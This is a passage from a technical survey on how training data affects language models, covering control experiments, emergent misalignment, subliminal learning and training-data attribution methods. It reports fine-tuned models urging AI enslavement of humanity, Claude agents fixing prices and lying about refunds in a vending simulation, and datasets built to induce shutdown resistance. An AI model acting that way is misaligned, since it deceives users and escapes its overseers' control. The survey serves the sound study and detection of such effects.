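Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that its content has little effect. They point out that the model trained on wrong answers scored only 3.2 points lower than the one trained on correct traces. But training on correct traces raised the score by only 9.6 points, so the wrong-answer run lost a third of the gain. Most of that loss comes from AIME, where the two models differed by three problems out of 30, which is too few to show whether correct final answers matter.

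A trace with a wrong final answer may still contain many correct steps, so the control removes correct conclusions but leaves much of the sound reasoning.

The digit experiment is more surprising, but a calculation suggests why the model could still learn with 70% of the digits replaced. If each replacement is a random digit from 0 to 9, one in ten happens to be right. The correct digit therefore still appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time, and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. A model that learned these proportions and then wrote the most likely digit would still be right. When every digit is replaced, all ten are equally likely, so the training text no longer favours the correct one. Enough correct digits remained in the 70% run for the model to learn from, so that run doesn't show that correct numbers are unimportant.

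Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, although the model still wrote long answers full of words such as "wait". Over 92% of its answers began with a phrase like "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Length and vocabulary are therefore not enough to cause the improvement. But the test doesn't cleanly separate structure from content, because a step makes no sense when shuffling puts it before a result it relies on. The model also picked up a bad habit from the shuffled traces, which may have cancelled out something useful it learned from them.

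### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Reinforcement learning allows an even more drastic control. Normally, a program checks the model's answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with other rules, including a coin toss. They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
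|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

A researcher who trained this model only with correct rewards would have credited them with the whole 29.1-point gain. But when Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama and OLMo 2 models, random and wrong rewards had little effect or made the models worse.

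The researchers think scores rose because training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it were right much less often. Random rewards raised the use of code to over 90%. Without any training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. Code isn't the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when answers with Python got no reward.

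Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen particular habits because the training algorithm caps how much one update can change a token's probability, which favours tokens that were already likely. When they removed the cap, some runs improved and others got worse. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. Their explanation is that a strong model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce one.

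Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

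Wu and Zhang's team also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, but training with random rewards did not. On MATH-500, Qwen scored much better without its official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, and much of the gain from training only brought it back to that level.

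Memorisation can't explain everything, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards sometimes helped OLMo 2 on newly generated problems. They trained two copies of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of the model's main training, and the other from slightly later, when its makers had begun adding more task-focused text. The later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the result depended on what the model had already learned.

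In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with meaningless tokens. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The best run exaggerates the effect, because finding it requires checking the models against correct answers, which the rewards were meant to exclude.

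*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the cause an open question. The practical lesson is the same whatever the cause. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running random-reward controls and testing several model families before crediting a gain to a new training method.

### Four sets of labels for the same news

These controls damaged traces or rewards, but the simplest case is a yes-or-no judgement with a label. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used one to train the base version of OLMo 2 7B to tell whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Each version of the model trained on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Four of the five versions also trained on 1,994 judgements of news articles:

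- One had correct labels.
- One had labels based on a stereotype. The more formal half of the human articles and the more formal half of the AI articles were labelled "AI", so the labels were right half the time.
- One had random labels.
- One had the same articles and layout, but a different question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the article was about politics.

Laubrock measured sensitivity, written d′, which shows how well a model's preference for the answer "AI" separates the two kinds of text:

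d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts that chance into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0, while an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1. A negative d′ means the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

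| Added judgements | New articles from the same sources | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The version with no added judgements shows that the ordinary conversations didn't teach the skill. The version with the unrelated question shows that practice at reading these articles and answering questions about them didn't teach it either. But neither version learned to answer reliably with the word "human" or "AI", so the advantage of correct labels might still have come from learning the form of the answer. The version with random labels rules that out, because it answered with one of the two words almost every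 time but was still close to guessing on the news articles and textbook summaries.

The results with stereotype labels show that not just any consistent rule about style would have worked as well. These labels helped slightly on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal than the human ones. This comparison is less well controlled, because the articles labelled "AI" for their formality also differed from the others in length, topic and the model that wrote them.

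So the correct labels mattered, and what the model learned from them also worked on newspaper articles written by GPT-5.4, not just on text from the two small models that wrote the AI articles for training. But "the AI-text detector" would be a misleading name for it, because on chat messages it gave the human message a higher "AI" score than the AI message in about two thirds of pairs (d′ = −0.58).

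Laubrock proposes that the model learned signs that distinguish AI news from human news, and that these signs point the other way in chats. To test this, he trained a probe on the original model's activations to separate the two kinds of news, then applied it to the chats, which it also ranked the wrong way round. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. Simple classifiers based on words or letters made the same mistake on the chats but matched the first model's answers less closely (correlations of 0.32 and 0.43).

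The probes also suggest that training added little to what the model could detect. The original model's activations already separated human from AI texts well, and training barely changed this. The labels mainly taught the model which of the signs it already detected to base its answer on. However, this was one fairly small model, and how readily it answered "AI" varied widely between the runs with random labels.

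### What a scrambled run can establish

If a model trained on scrambled labels does as well as one trained on correct labels, the correct labels weren't needed for the skill. If it does worse, something in the correct labels mattered, though not necessarily what the model's name suggests. Laubrock's detector, for example, was trained on correct labels but learned something about news.

Even if a model can reach a similar score without correct labels, those labels may still teach it something, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, both correct and random rewards at first increased Qwen's use of Python. With further training on correct rewards, Qwen used Python less as it became better at solving problems in words. Comparing only early scores would have missed this change. A finding that correct labels weren't needed also holds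 only for the model and test in question, as the results for Llama and OLMo 2 show.

A worse score after scrambling can also mislead, because training on scrambled data may itself harm the model. In the digit experiment, the model trained on correct traces scored 63.6 points higher than the one trained on entirely random digits, but only 9.6 points higher than the original Qwen. Most of the 63.6-point gap therefore reflects the harm done by random digits, so the comparison should include the original model.

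The result of a control run can also depend on chance. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, the best of 16 runs raised a model's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A researcher who ran that control once could have concluded either that correct answers were unnecessary or that they were essential, depending on the run.

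## Datasets whose effects people fail to predict by reading them

Carefully reading the datasets would have caught some of the problems described so far, without the expense of control runs. For example, anyone who read CoCoNot's 250 questions about inventions could have noticed that every premise was false. But some datasets change a model in ways that hardly anyone foresees, even when they can read all the text.

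The best-known case involves insecure code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which a user asked for ordinary help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as a reader of the data would have expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

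Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. The researchers chose the questions, so 20% isn't the rate in everyday use. Still, nothing in the training data mentions enslaving anyone.

They also trained control models, which help to narrow down the cause.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the answer contains | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary help | Flawed code, with no warning | Yes |
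| Secure code | Ordinary help | Sound code | No |
| Insecure code for teaching | Flawed code, for a legitimate purpose such as a class | Flawed code | No |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on these experiments, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and didn't arise with either control. Fine-tuning on programming isn't enough to cause the hostility, since the secure code didn't produce it. Flawed code isn't enough either, because training on the teaching data, where the user had asked for such code, didn't make the models hostile.

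The usual interpretation is that the model learned from the intent that the answers imply. It is malicious to slip a security hole into a beginner's program but helpful to supply one for a security class. The controls fit this interpretation but don't prove it, because the requests differ in wording as well as in what they imply. A model trained on the teaching data could have learned to write flawed code on request without any change of character. Permission also mattered in Jose and Stastny's experiment with reward hacking, where learning to cheat caused wider misalignment unless a training prompt allowed the cheating.

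A reviewer who read only the answers would describe both insecure-code datasets the same way and might call both models "the insecure-code model". The reviewer can see the difference that mattered only by reading each answer together with its request, and even then has to guess how broadly the model will generalize what it learns.

The unexpected effects can also be harmless. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were the nineteenth century. Someone reading those names would probably expect the model only to use old names for birds.

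### Traits passed on through numbers

A reader who knows about such effects can at least see something in the data that might explain them. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, the data shows nothing suspicious. A teacher model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the text picks up the trait.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on the insecure code to serve as the teacher. They had it write sequences of numbers, then threw out any answer that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, 911 and 187 (the section of California's penal code that covers murder). Training a student on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

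The student normally has to start from the same model as the teacher. A short calculation suggests why. Let Δ_T be the small change in the starting model's parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each of the model's outputs when it writes numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its parameters change by

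Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If the teacher's change came from training on the trait, a small step partly in that direction also strengthens the trait in the student. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind that holds whatever the outputs are about, but it covers only one small step and doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

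Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its trait score is a + b, and its number output is a − 0.5b. Training a teacher for the trait raises both weights to 0.1, so the teacher has a trait score of 0.2 and a number output of 0.05. A student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only until its number output is also 0.05. Gradient descent changes its weights in the proportion 1 to −0.5, so they end at 0.04 and −0.02. The student's trait score is then 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's, although it never trained on the trait.

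Now suppose that a different model's trait score is calculated the same way, but its number output is 0.5a − b. Training it to output the same number, 0.05, gives weights of a = 0.02 and b = −0.04 and a trait score of −0.02, so this student moves away from the trait.

The numbers' effect depends on which model wrote them and which model trains on them, so reading them more carefully wouldn't help predict it. Developers should therefore record where synthetic text came from. They often train a model on text from an earlier copy of itself, which can easily meet the condition that the two models share a starting point.

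### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Researchers built those datasets to study an effect, but there is also an example from a commercial model. Claude Opus 4.7's business training contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic describes the training as focused on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Both aims seem reasonable for a model that will negotiate with other companies' software for a customer.

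Ye and colleagues call the cause a dataset, but Anthropic refers to training environments, in which a model typically practises tasks and earns rewards. There may have been no fixed set of texts to read. Anthropic says it monitors the effects of different environments but doesn't otherwise explain how it traced the dishonesty to this training, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

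After Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, the company Andon Labs tested the model on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other behaviour.

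Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted about twice the price Opus 4.7 had negotiated with suppliers. Anthropic attributes the weaker performance to the same removal.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 again with less reasoning effort, and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it more often ran out of room and had to condense its record of events. Andon Labs suspects it was forgetting things.

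The gain in honesty may have other causes too. Opus 4.8 also became more honest about failures in its coding work, a very different task from running a vending machine. When it turned down an unethical deal, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. It is accurate to call Opus 4.8 "the model without the business training" in this comparison, but calling it "the honest model" would go beyond the evidence.

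### Thousands of datasets with hidden effects

Ye and colleagues counted only about ninety datasets with surprising effects in earlier work, too few to show how often people fail to foresee a side effect. They had programs write and revise thousands of small datasets, looking for ones that changed a model's behaviour but gave no sign that they would. They kept 6,575, each with about 150 prompts and answers and aimed at one of eight behaviours, including acting distressed, threatening the user, resisting shutdown and speaking as if in the nineteenth century.

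They measured three properties:

- *Elicitation* is how strongly training on the dataset brings out the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and gave it 75 to 96 test prompts, most of which didn't mention the behaviour. A judge model scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. To count, the average had to exceed the top of the 95% confidence interval for the original model.
- *Naturalness* is how much the dataset looks like real fine-tuning data. A judge repeatedly chose the more realistic of two datasets, and the Bradley-Terry formula, described earlier for reward models, turned these choices into ratings.
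- *Surprisingness* is how badly other models predict the effect from the data. In one version, three models each picked a behaviour from a list, and the score was the share that missed the right one. In another, a single model wrote down four guesses without a list.

By these measures, many of the datasets look as natural as the real training data for Tülu 3. In one, the answers to everyday questions show no sign of distress, yet the model trained on them apologized repeatedly when criticized. The insecure code that Betley and colleagues used looks far less natural, so a reviewer would be more likely to examine it.

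For 20% of the datasets, all three models missed the behaviour. If each had guessed at random among eight behaviours, all three would have missed it about 67% of the time (0.875³). So the text usually contained some clue that a strong model could use. Even without a list of behaviours to choose from, one of the four guesses at least partly matched the behaviour for 81% of the datasets.

The researchers acknowledge that some datasets fail to reproduce their effect on retraining, and that the effects are often modest. To confirm an effect, they had a stronger judge rescore the same answers, which can catch the first judge's mistakes but not an effect that arose by chance in one training run. Better evidence comes from training five other models on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five, even though two of them are Llama models and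 the search had used only Qwen.

### How well researchers predicted the effects

Ye and colleagues then tested 25 machine-learning researchers on 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour, with a range of scores for surprisingness and naturalness. Each participant read nine datasets and chose one of the eight behaviours for each. One of the nine showed its behaviour openly to check attention, and the study excluded four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions.

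Most datasets produced several of the behaviours, so the study counted a prediction as right if it named any of them. A random guess would then be right 50% of the time. Under a stricter score, only the behaviour the dataset was meant to produce counted as right.

| | Any behaviour the dataset produces | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
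| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The looser score makes everyone look better at predicting than they are. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so a participant who gave that answer every time without reading anything would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol gained most of its extra 29 points on this score from the same answer. Ye and colleagues think the behaviour is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown, which it otherwise often answers with a disclaimer or a stock refusal.

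The stricter score is therefore more informative. By that score, the researchers were right roughly 35 times out of 168, compared with 21 expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right roughly 96 times. So the data contained evidence of what a model would learn from it, but the researchers mostly failed to use that evidence.

That doesn't prove that careful reading is useless, because most participants didn't read much. They saw ten examples from each dataset unless they asked for all 150, and they looked beyond the first ten in only 35% of trials. The median time per dataset was 2.6 minutes. A developer with a week to examine one dataset might do better, but wouldn't have a list of eight behaviours that included the right answer.

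The figures also don't describe ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee. This made a low score more likely, so the score doesn't imply that researchers would misjudge a hospital's clinical notes four times out of five. The study shows that a dataset can look harmless to experts and still have a side effect, but not how often this happens by accident.

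Larger models weren't always better at predicting side effects, so developers can't count on the problem disappearing as models grow. Still, a strong model can read all 150 examples in every dataset, so it seems worthwhile to ask one for predictions before training. Those predictions are best used as a list of things to test. If the model predicts no side effects, that is only weak evidence that the data are safe.

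### Comparing the model before and after training

Another approach is to train the model and then look for anything that has changed. SURF, the program that found misplaced behaviour in Tülu 3, needs a description of the failure to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, propose a method that doesn't:

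1. They sort a large collection of prompts into groups on similar subjects, and have the original and the changed model answer the same prompts.
2. For each group, a third model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, such as that one model hedges more.
3. A fourth model sees other answers from the same group without knowing which model wrote them. It scores each from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the proposed difference.
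4. A statistical test checks whether these scores separate the two models. Because the method tests many proposals at once, a correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

Step 3 needs separate answers because a model can always find some difference between two small sets of text. A pattern that exists only in the first 20 pairs should fail on new ones.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with and without an instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. Using prompts about other subjects, the method identified the persona at least once in every run, and on average it did so for 65% of the prompt groups. The average AUC, the measure behind Laubrock's sensitivity scores, was 0.94.

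A persona in a prompt is probably easier to detect than a side effect of fine-tuning, and changes to the model itself did give weaker signals. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. On prompts about personality and opinions, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.74. After knowledge editing, which alters particular facts in a model, 41 of 135 passed, with an average AUC of 0.63.

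The number of confirmed differences depends heavily on the prompts, so it doesn't reliably measure the size of a change. On prompts from a collection about social stereotypes, knowledge editing produced more confirmed differences than the reasoning traces did, about 37 out of 50 compared with 25. A comparison that used only programming questions could miss the hostility in the insecure-code model.

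Comparing activations makes the choice of prompts less important. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran random, unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning and measured the difference in activations at the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. The method worked on models with planted false facts, emergent misalignment and traits from subliminal learning.

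The traces suggest that narrow training makes a model slightly more likely to produce its training material even where it is irrelevant. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the traces largely disappeared. Commercial developers usually train on broad mixtures, so the method may reveal less about their models. Recovering the subject of the training data also doesn't show what the model learned from it. An auditor who finds that a model was trained on code with security holes still has to ask it about other subjects to see whether its behavior changed there too.

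Both methods can find a change that nobody predicted, but neither shows which feature of the data caused it. Identifying the feature still takes a control run, such as the one with insecure code meant for teaching.

### Rival explanations of the side effects

Betley and colleagues' results don't show how bad behaviour spreads from one task to others, and Nature Asia notes that this remains unclear. Ye and colleagues sort the proposed explanations into three groups. Each group implies something different about which datasets will have side effects.

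| Explanation | What fine-tuning changes | Datasets that should have side effects | Effect on a different starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of a persona | The character the model plays | Those with answers that suggest a particular kind of speaker | Similar, if it learned about the same kinds of people |
| Ordinary learning from data | Responses to prompts that resemble the training prompts | Those that share features with many other prompts | Similar, if it picks up the same features |
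| Geometry of internal features | A direction inside the model that also affects other behaviour | Those that push in that direction, whatever they are about | Possibly none |

Marks, Lindsey and Olah defend the first explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A model's original training includes text by and about many kinds of people, so the model learns to write as any of them. Fine-tuning then makes some characters more likely than others. Code with undisclosed security holes suggests a malicious character, who would also give bad advice about other things, and outdated bird names suggest someone from the nineteenth century. This explanation fits the control in which the insecure code was for teaching, since a helpful instructor might write the same code.

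Ordinary learning can explain that control too. The user's request is part of the training text, so writing flawed code when asked is a different lesson from writing it unasked. On this account, side effects should weaken as the test questions become less like the training data, and examples of good behaviour in the same kind of setting should limit them. Tülu 3's false denials about inventions followed this pattern. Ordinary learning less easily explains why programming examples would affect opinions about humanity, unless the model already used some of the same features for both.

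*Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives a related explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If that is right, a model should mainly return to how it behaved before the safety training, and fine-tuning on many unrelated subjects should have similar effects. The frequent resistance to shutdown among models trained on Ye and colleagues' datasets fits this well. But erosion alone doesn't explain why training on secure code left GPT-4o's behaviour intact, or why training on bird names would make a model respond as if it were in the nineteenth century.

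The geometric explanation is strongest for subliminal learning. A human reader wouldn't infer a malicious speaker from a list of numbers, and the list shares few features with a question about philosophy. If the meaning of the numbers implied such a speaker, a different model should also learn the trait. In the worked example above, the outcome instead depends on how each model's weights connect the numbers to the trait.

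This explanation fits less well with the insecure code, which affected models from different families, and with the many datasets that changed both Qwen and Llama. Different models may develop similar internal directions, but the theory would then need a way to predict when they will. A persona could also be such a direction, so the first and third explanations may describe the same change at different levels.

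Ye and colleagues found that a dataset's effect carried over to all five other models 84% of the time when all three auditor models had predicted it, and 53% of the time when none had. Perhaps effects that come from the meaning of the text are easier to predict and more likely to appear in any model, while the others depend on the details of Qwen3-1.7B. Differences in strength could also explain the result, because a weak effect would be harder to predict and less likely to reach significance in another model. Comparing predictable and surprising datasets with equally strong effects would help separate these explanations.

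## How the influence of training examples is estimated

Once someone has found an unexpected change in a fine-tuned model, the next step is to trace it to particular training examples. The methods for doing this are called *training data attribution*. Most of them estimate an example's influence by predicting how the model would behave if its makers had left that example out.

The direct way to find out is to leave the example out and train again. One picks an output f to measure, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and compares two models:

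influence of example z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on all the data)

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's influence by training the model again without it, which takes an extra training run for every example. Laubrock's AI-text detector learned from 1,994 labelled articles, so scoring all of them would take 1,994 more fine-tuning runs. In practice it would take several times that number, because the difference one article makes can easily be smaller than the difference between two runs on the same data. Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that need less computation.

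### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older method from statistics that needs no retraining. It calculates what happens when an example's weight in training falls very slightly, then extrapolates to removing the example altogether:

change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

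- n is the number of training examples, and θ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on example z, and ∇L(z, θ) is its gradient, a list showing how fast that loss rises as each parameter rises.
- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data resist a shift of the parameters in each direction. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
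- ∇f(θ) shows how fast the output f changes with each parameter. The raised ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

At the end of training, the loss gradients from all the examples sum to zero. Removing example z takes away its share, (1/n)∇L(z, θ), so the parameters shift until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. Multiplying the removed share by H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian of the training loss, estimates this shift, and multiplying the shift by ∇f estimates the change in the output.

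A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing squared error. The best fit is their average, 4. Without the 10, the best fit is 2, so the true change in θ from removing the 10 is −2.

For the influence function, the loss on the 10 is (θ − 10)², and its gradient at θ = 4 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The second derivative of each loss is 2, so H = 2. The output is θ, so ∇f = 1. The predicted change is (1/4) × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.5.

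| Number removed | New fit | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

The predictions are too small because they assume that the fit keeps moving at its initial rate. If the 10 has weight w, the fit is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). When w starts to fall from 1, the fit moves at a rate of 1.5 per unit of weight, but the rate rises to 2.67 by the time w reaches 0, because there is less total weight holding the fit in place. The formula divides the lost pull of the 10 among four examples, including the 10 itself, although only three will remain.

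Each prediction here is three quarters of the true change. With n examples the fraction is (n − 1)/n, so the error is negligible when removing one example from a million. It can become significant again when the scores of a large group are added up. For the 3 and the 10 together, the predicted changes sum to −1.25. Removing both leaves 1 and 2, so the average falls from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5, which is twice the prediction.

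### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, follows the training run instead. Each time training uses example z, the loss on a test example z′ goes up or down a little, and TracIn adds up these changes. For small steps, the total reduction is approximately

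TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z′, θₜ)

Here θₜ is the parameters at step t, ηₜ is the step size, and the sum runs over the steps that used z. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on z′. Developers rarely keep the parameters from every step, so the practical version sums over a few saved checkpoints.

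Unlike leave-one-out retraining, TracIn divides the whole improvement between the start and end of training among the examples. Suppose training on the four numbers starts at 0 and each step is 0.25 times the average gradient. The fit then goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and so on towards 4. Once it is there, the 10 still pushes it up by 0.75 at every step, and the other three numbers together push it down by 0.75. TracIn credits each number with its pushes, so the 10's credit keeps growing for as long as training runs, even though the fit has stopped moving.

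Unrolled differentiation follows the run too, but it takes account of how later steps undo earlier ones. It treats the entire run as one long formula and differentiates it with respect to z's weight. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, give a result that amounts to this:

change in the final parameters when z is removed ≈ Σ (ηₖ / B) Jₖ gₖ

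The sum again runs over the steps k that used z. B is the number of examples in each step, gₖ is z's gradient at that step, and Jₖ is the part of the step's effect that remains at the end of training. Jₖ is the product of the factors (1 − ηH) for all later steps. With the four numbers, this factor is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so each new step halves the effect of the earlier ones.

The difference between unrolling and influence functions matters when training stops early, as fine-tuning often does. After one step, the fit to the four numbers is 2. Without the 10's contribution to that step, it would be 0.75, a change of −1.25, which is exactly what unrolling gives. An influence function treats 2 as the best possible fit and predicts a change of −2. With more steps, both estimates approach −1.5.

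Exact unrolling used to require storing every intermediate version of the model, and in 2024 Bae and colleagues knew of no case with more than 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and needs only about six checkpoints. If σ is the curvature in some direction, an influence function multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1/σ. Within a segment of K steps of size η, SOURCE multiplies it by

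(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

After long training this is nearly 1/σ. After short training, or where the loss is almost flat, it is close to ηK, so the example's effect is its gradient times the amount of training. SOURCE can also treat original training and fine-tuning as separate segments, whereas an influence function assumes the final parameters are the best fit to both sets of data at once.

Newer methods make exact unrolling practical by recomputing the intermediate models. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes how the program saves occasional checkpoints and reruns the steps from the nearest one whenever it needs a model in between. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used this method to predict almost exactly how a model's outputs would change with its training data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation covers every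 possible subset of the data but only one output. Each further output normally needs another pass through the training run.

### Learning the scores from retrained models

Datamodels avoid gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many models on random subsets of the data, recorded the output of each, and used linear regression to predict the output from the list of examples included. The regression picks the scores β that minimise

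(1/m) Σ (sum of β over the examples in Sⱼ − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σ |βᵢ|

Here S₁ to Sₘ are the subsets and f(Sⱼ) is the output of the model trained on Sⱼ. The last term, weighted by λ, pushes small scores to zero, because most examples hardly affect any given output. On image classifiers, the predictions for new subsets matched the true outputs almost perfectly.

The four numbers form six subsets of two, with fits ranging from 1.5 (for 1 and 2) to 6.5 (for 3 and 10). Without the penalty term, scores of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5 predict all six fits exactly. But the same scores predict a fit of 8 for all four numbers, when the actual fit is 4. A datamodel's scores hold for subsets of the size it was trained on, so they don't directly give the effect of removing one example from the full set.

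The drawback is cost, since accurate scores can require tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, tried to get similar accuracy from a handful:

1. They approximate the output as a straight-line function of the parameters, close to their trained values. The network then behaves like logistic regression, with gradients as its inputs.
2. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
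3. They apply a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. They average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. They shrink all the scores towards zero, so that the smallest become exactly zero.

For a single model, training example i gets the score

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

φ(z) is the shortened gradient for the output in question, φᵢ is the one for training example i, and Φ is the table of all the φᵢ. The middle term, (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, does the job of the inverse Hessian. The model's probability for the correct answer to example i is pᵢ, so examples it already finds easy get little credit. The textbook formula has a denominator of the kind that would correct −1.5 to −2 in the four-number case, but Park and colleagues dropped it because it made little difference.

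TRAK did about as well as datamodels on image classifiers and on a small language model fine-tuned to judge answers to questions, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation. However, shortening the gradients in step 2 can make TRAK less accurate. In one test in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), it picked the right top example 68% of the time when the gradients were shortened to 1,350 numbers, but only 26% of the time when they were shortened to 450.

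### What makes language models hard

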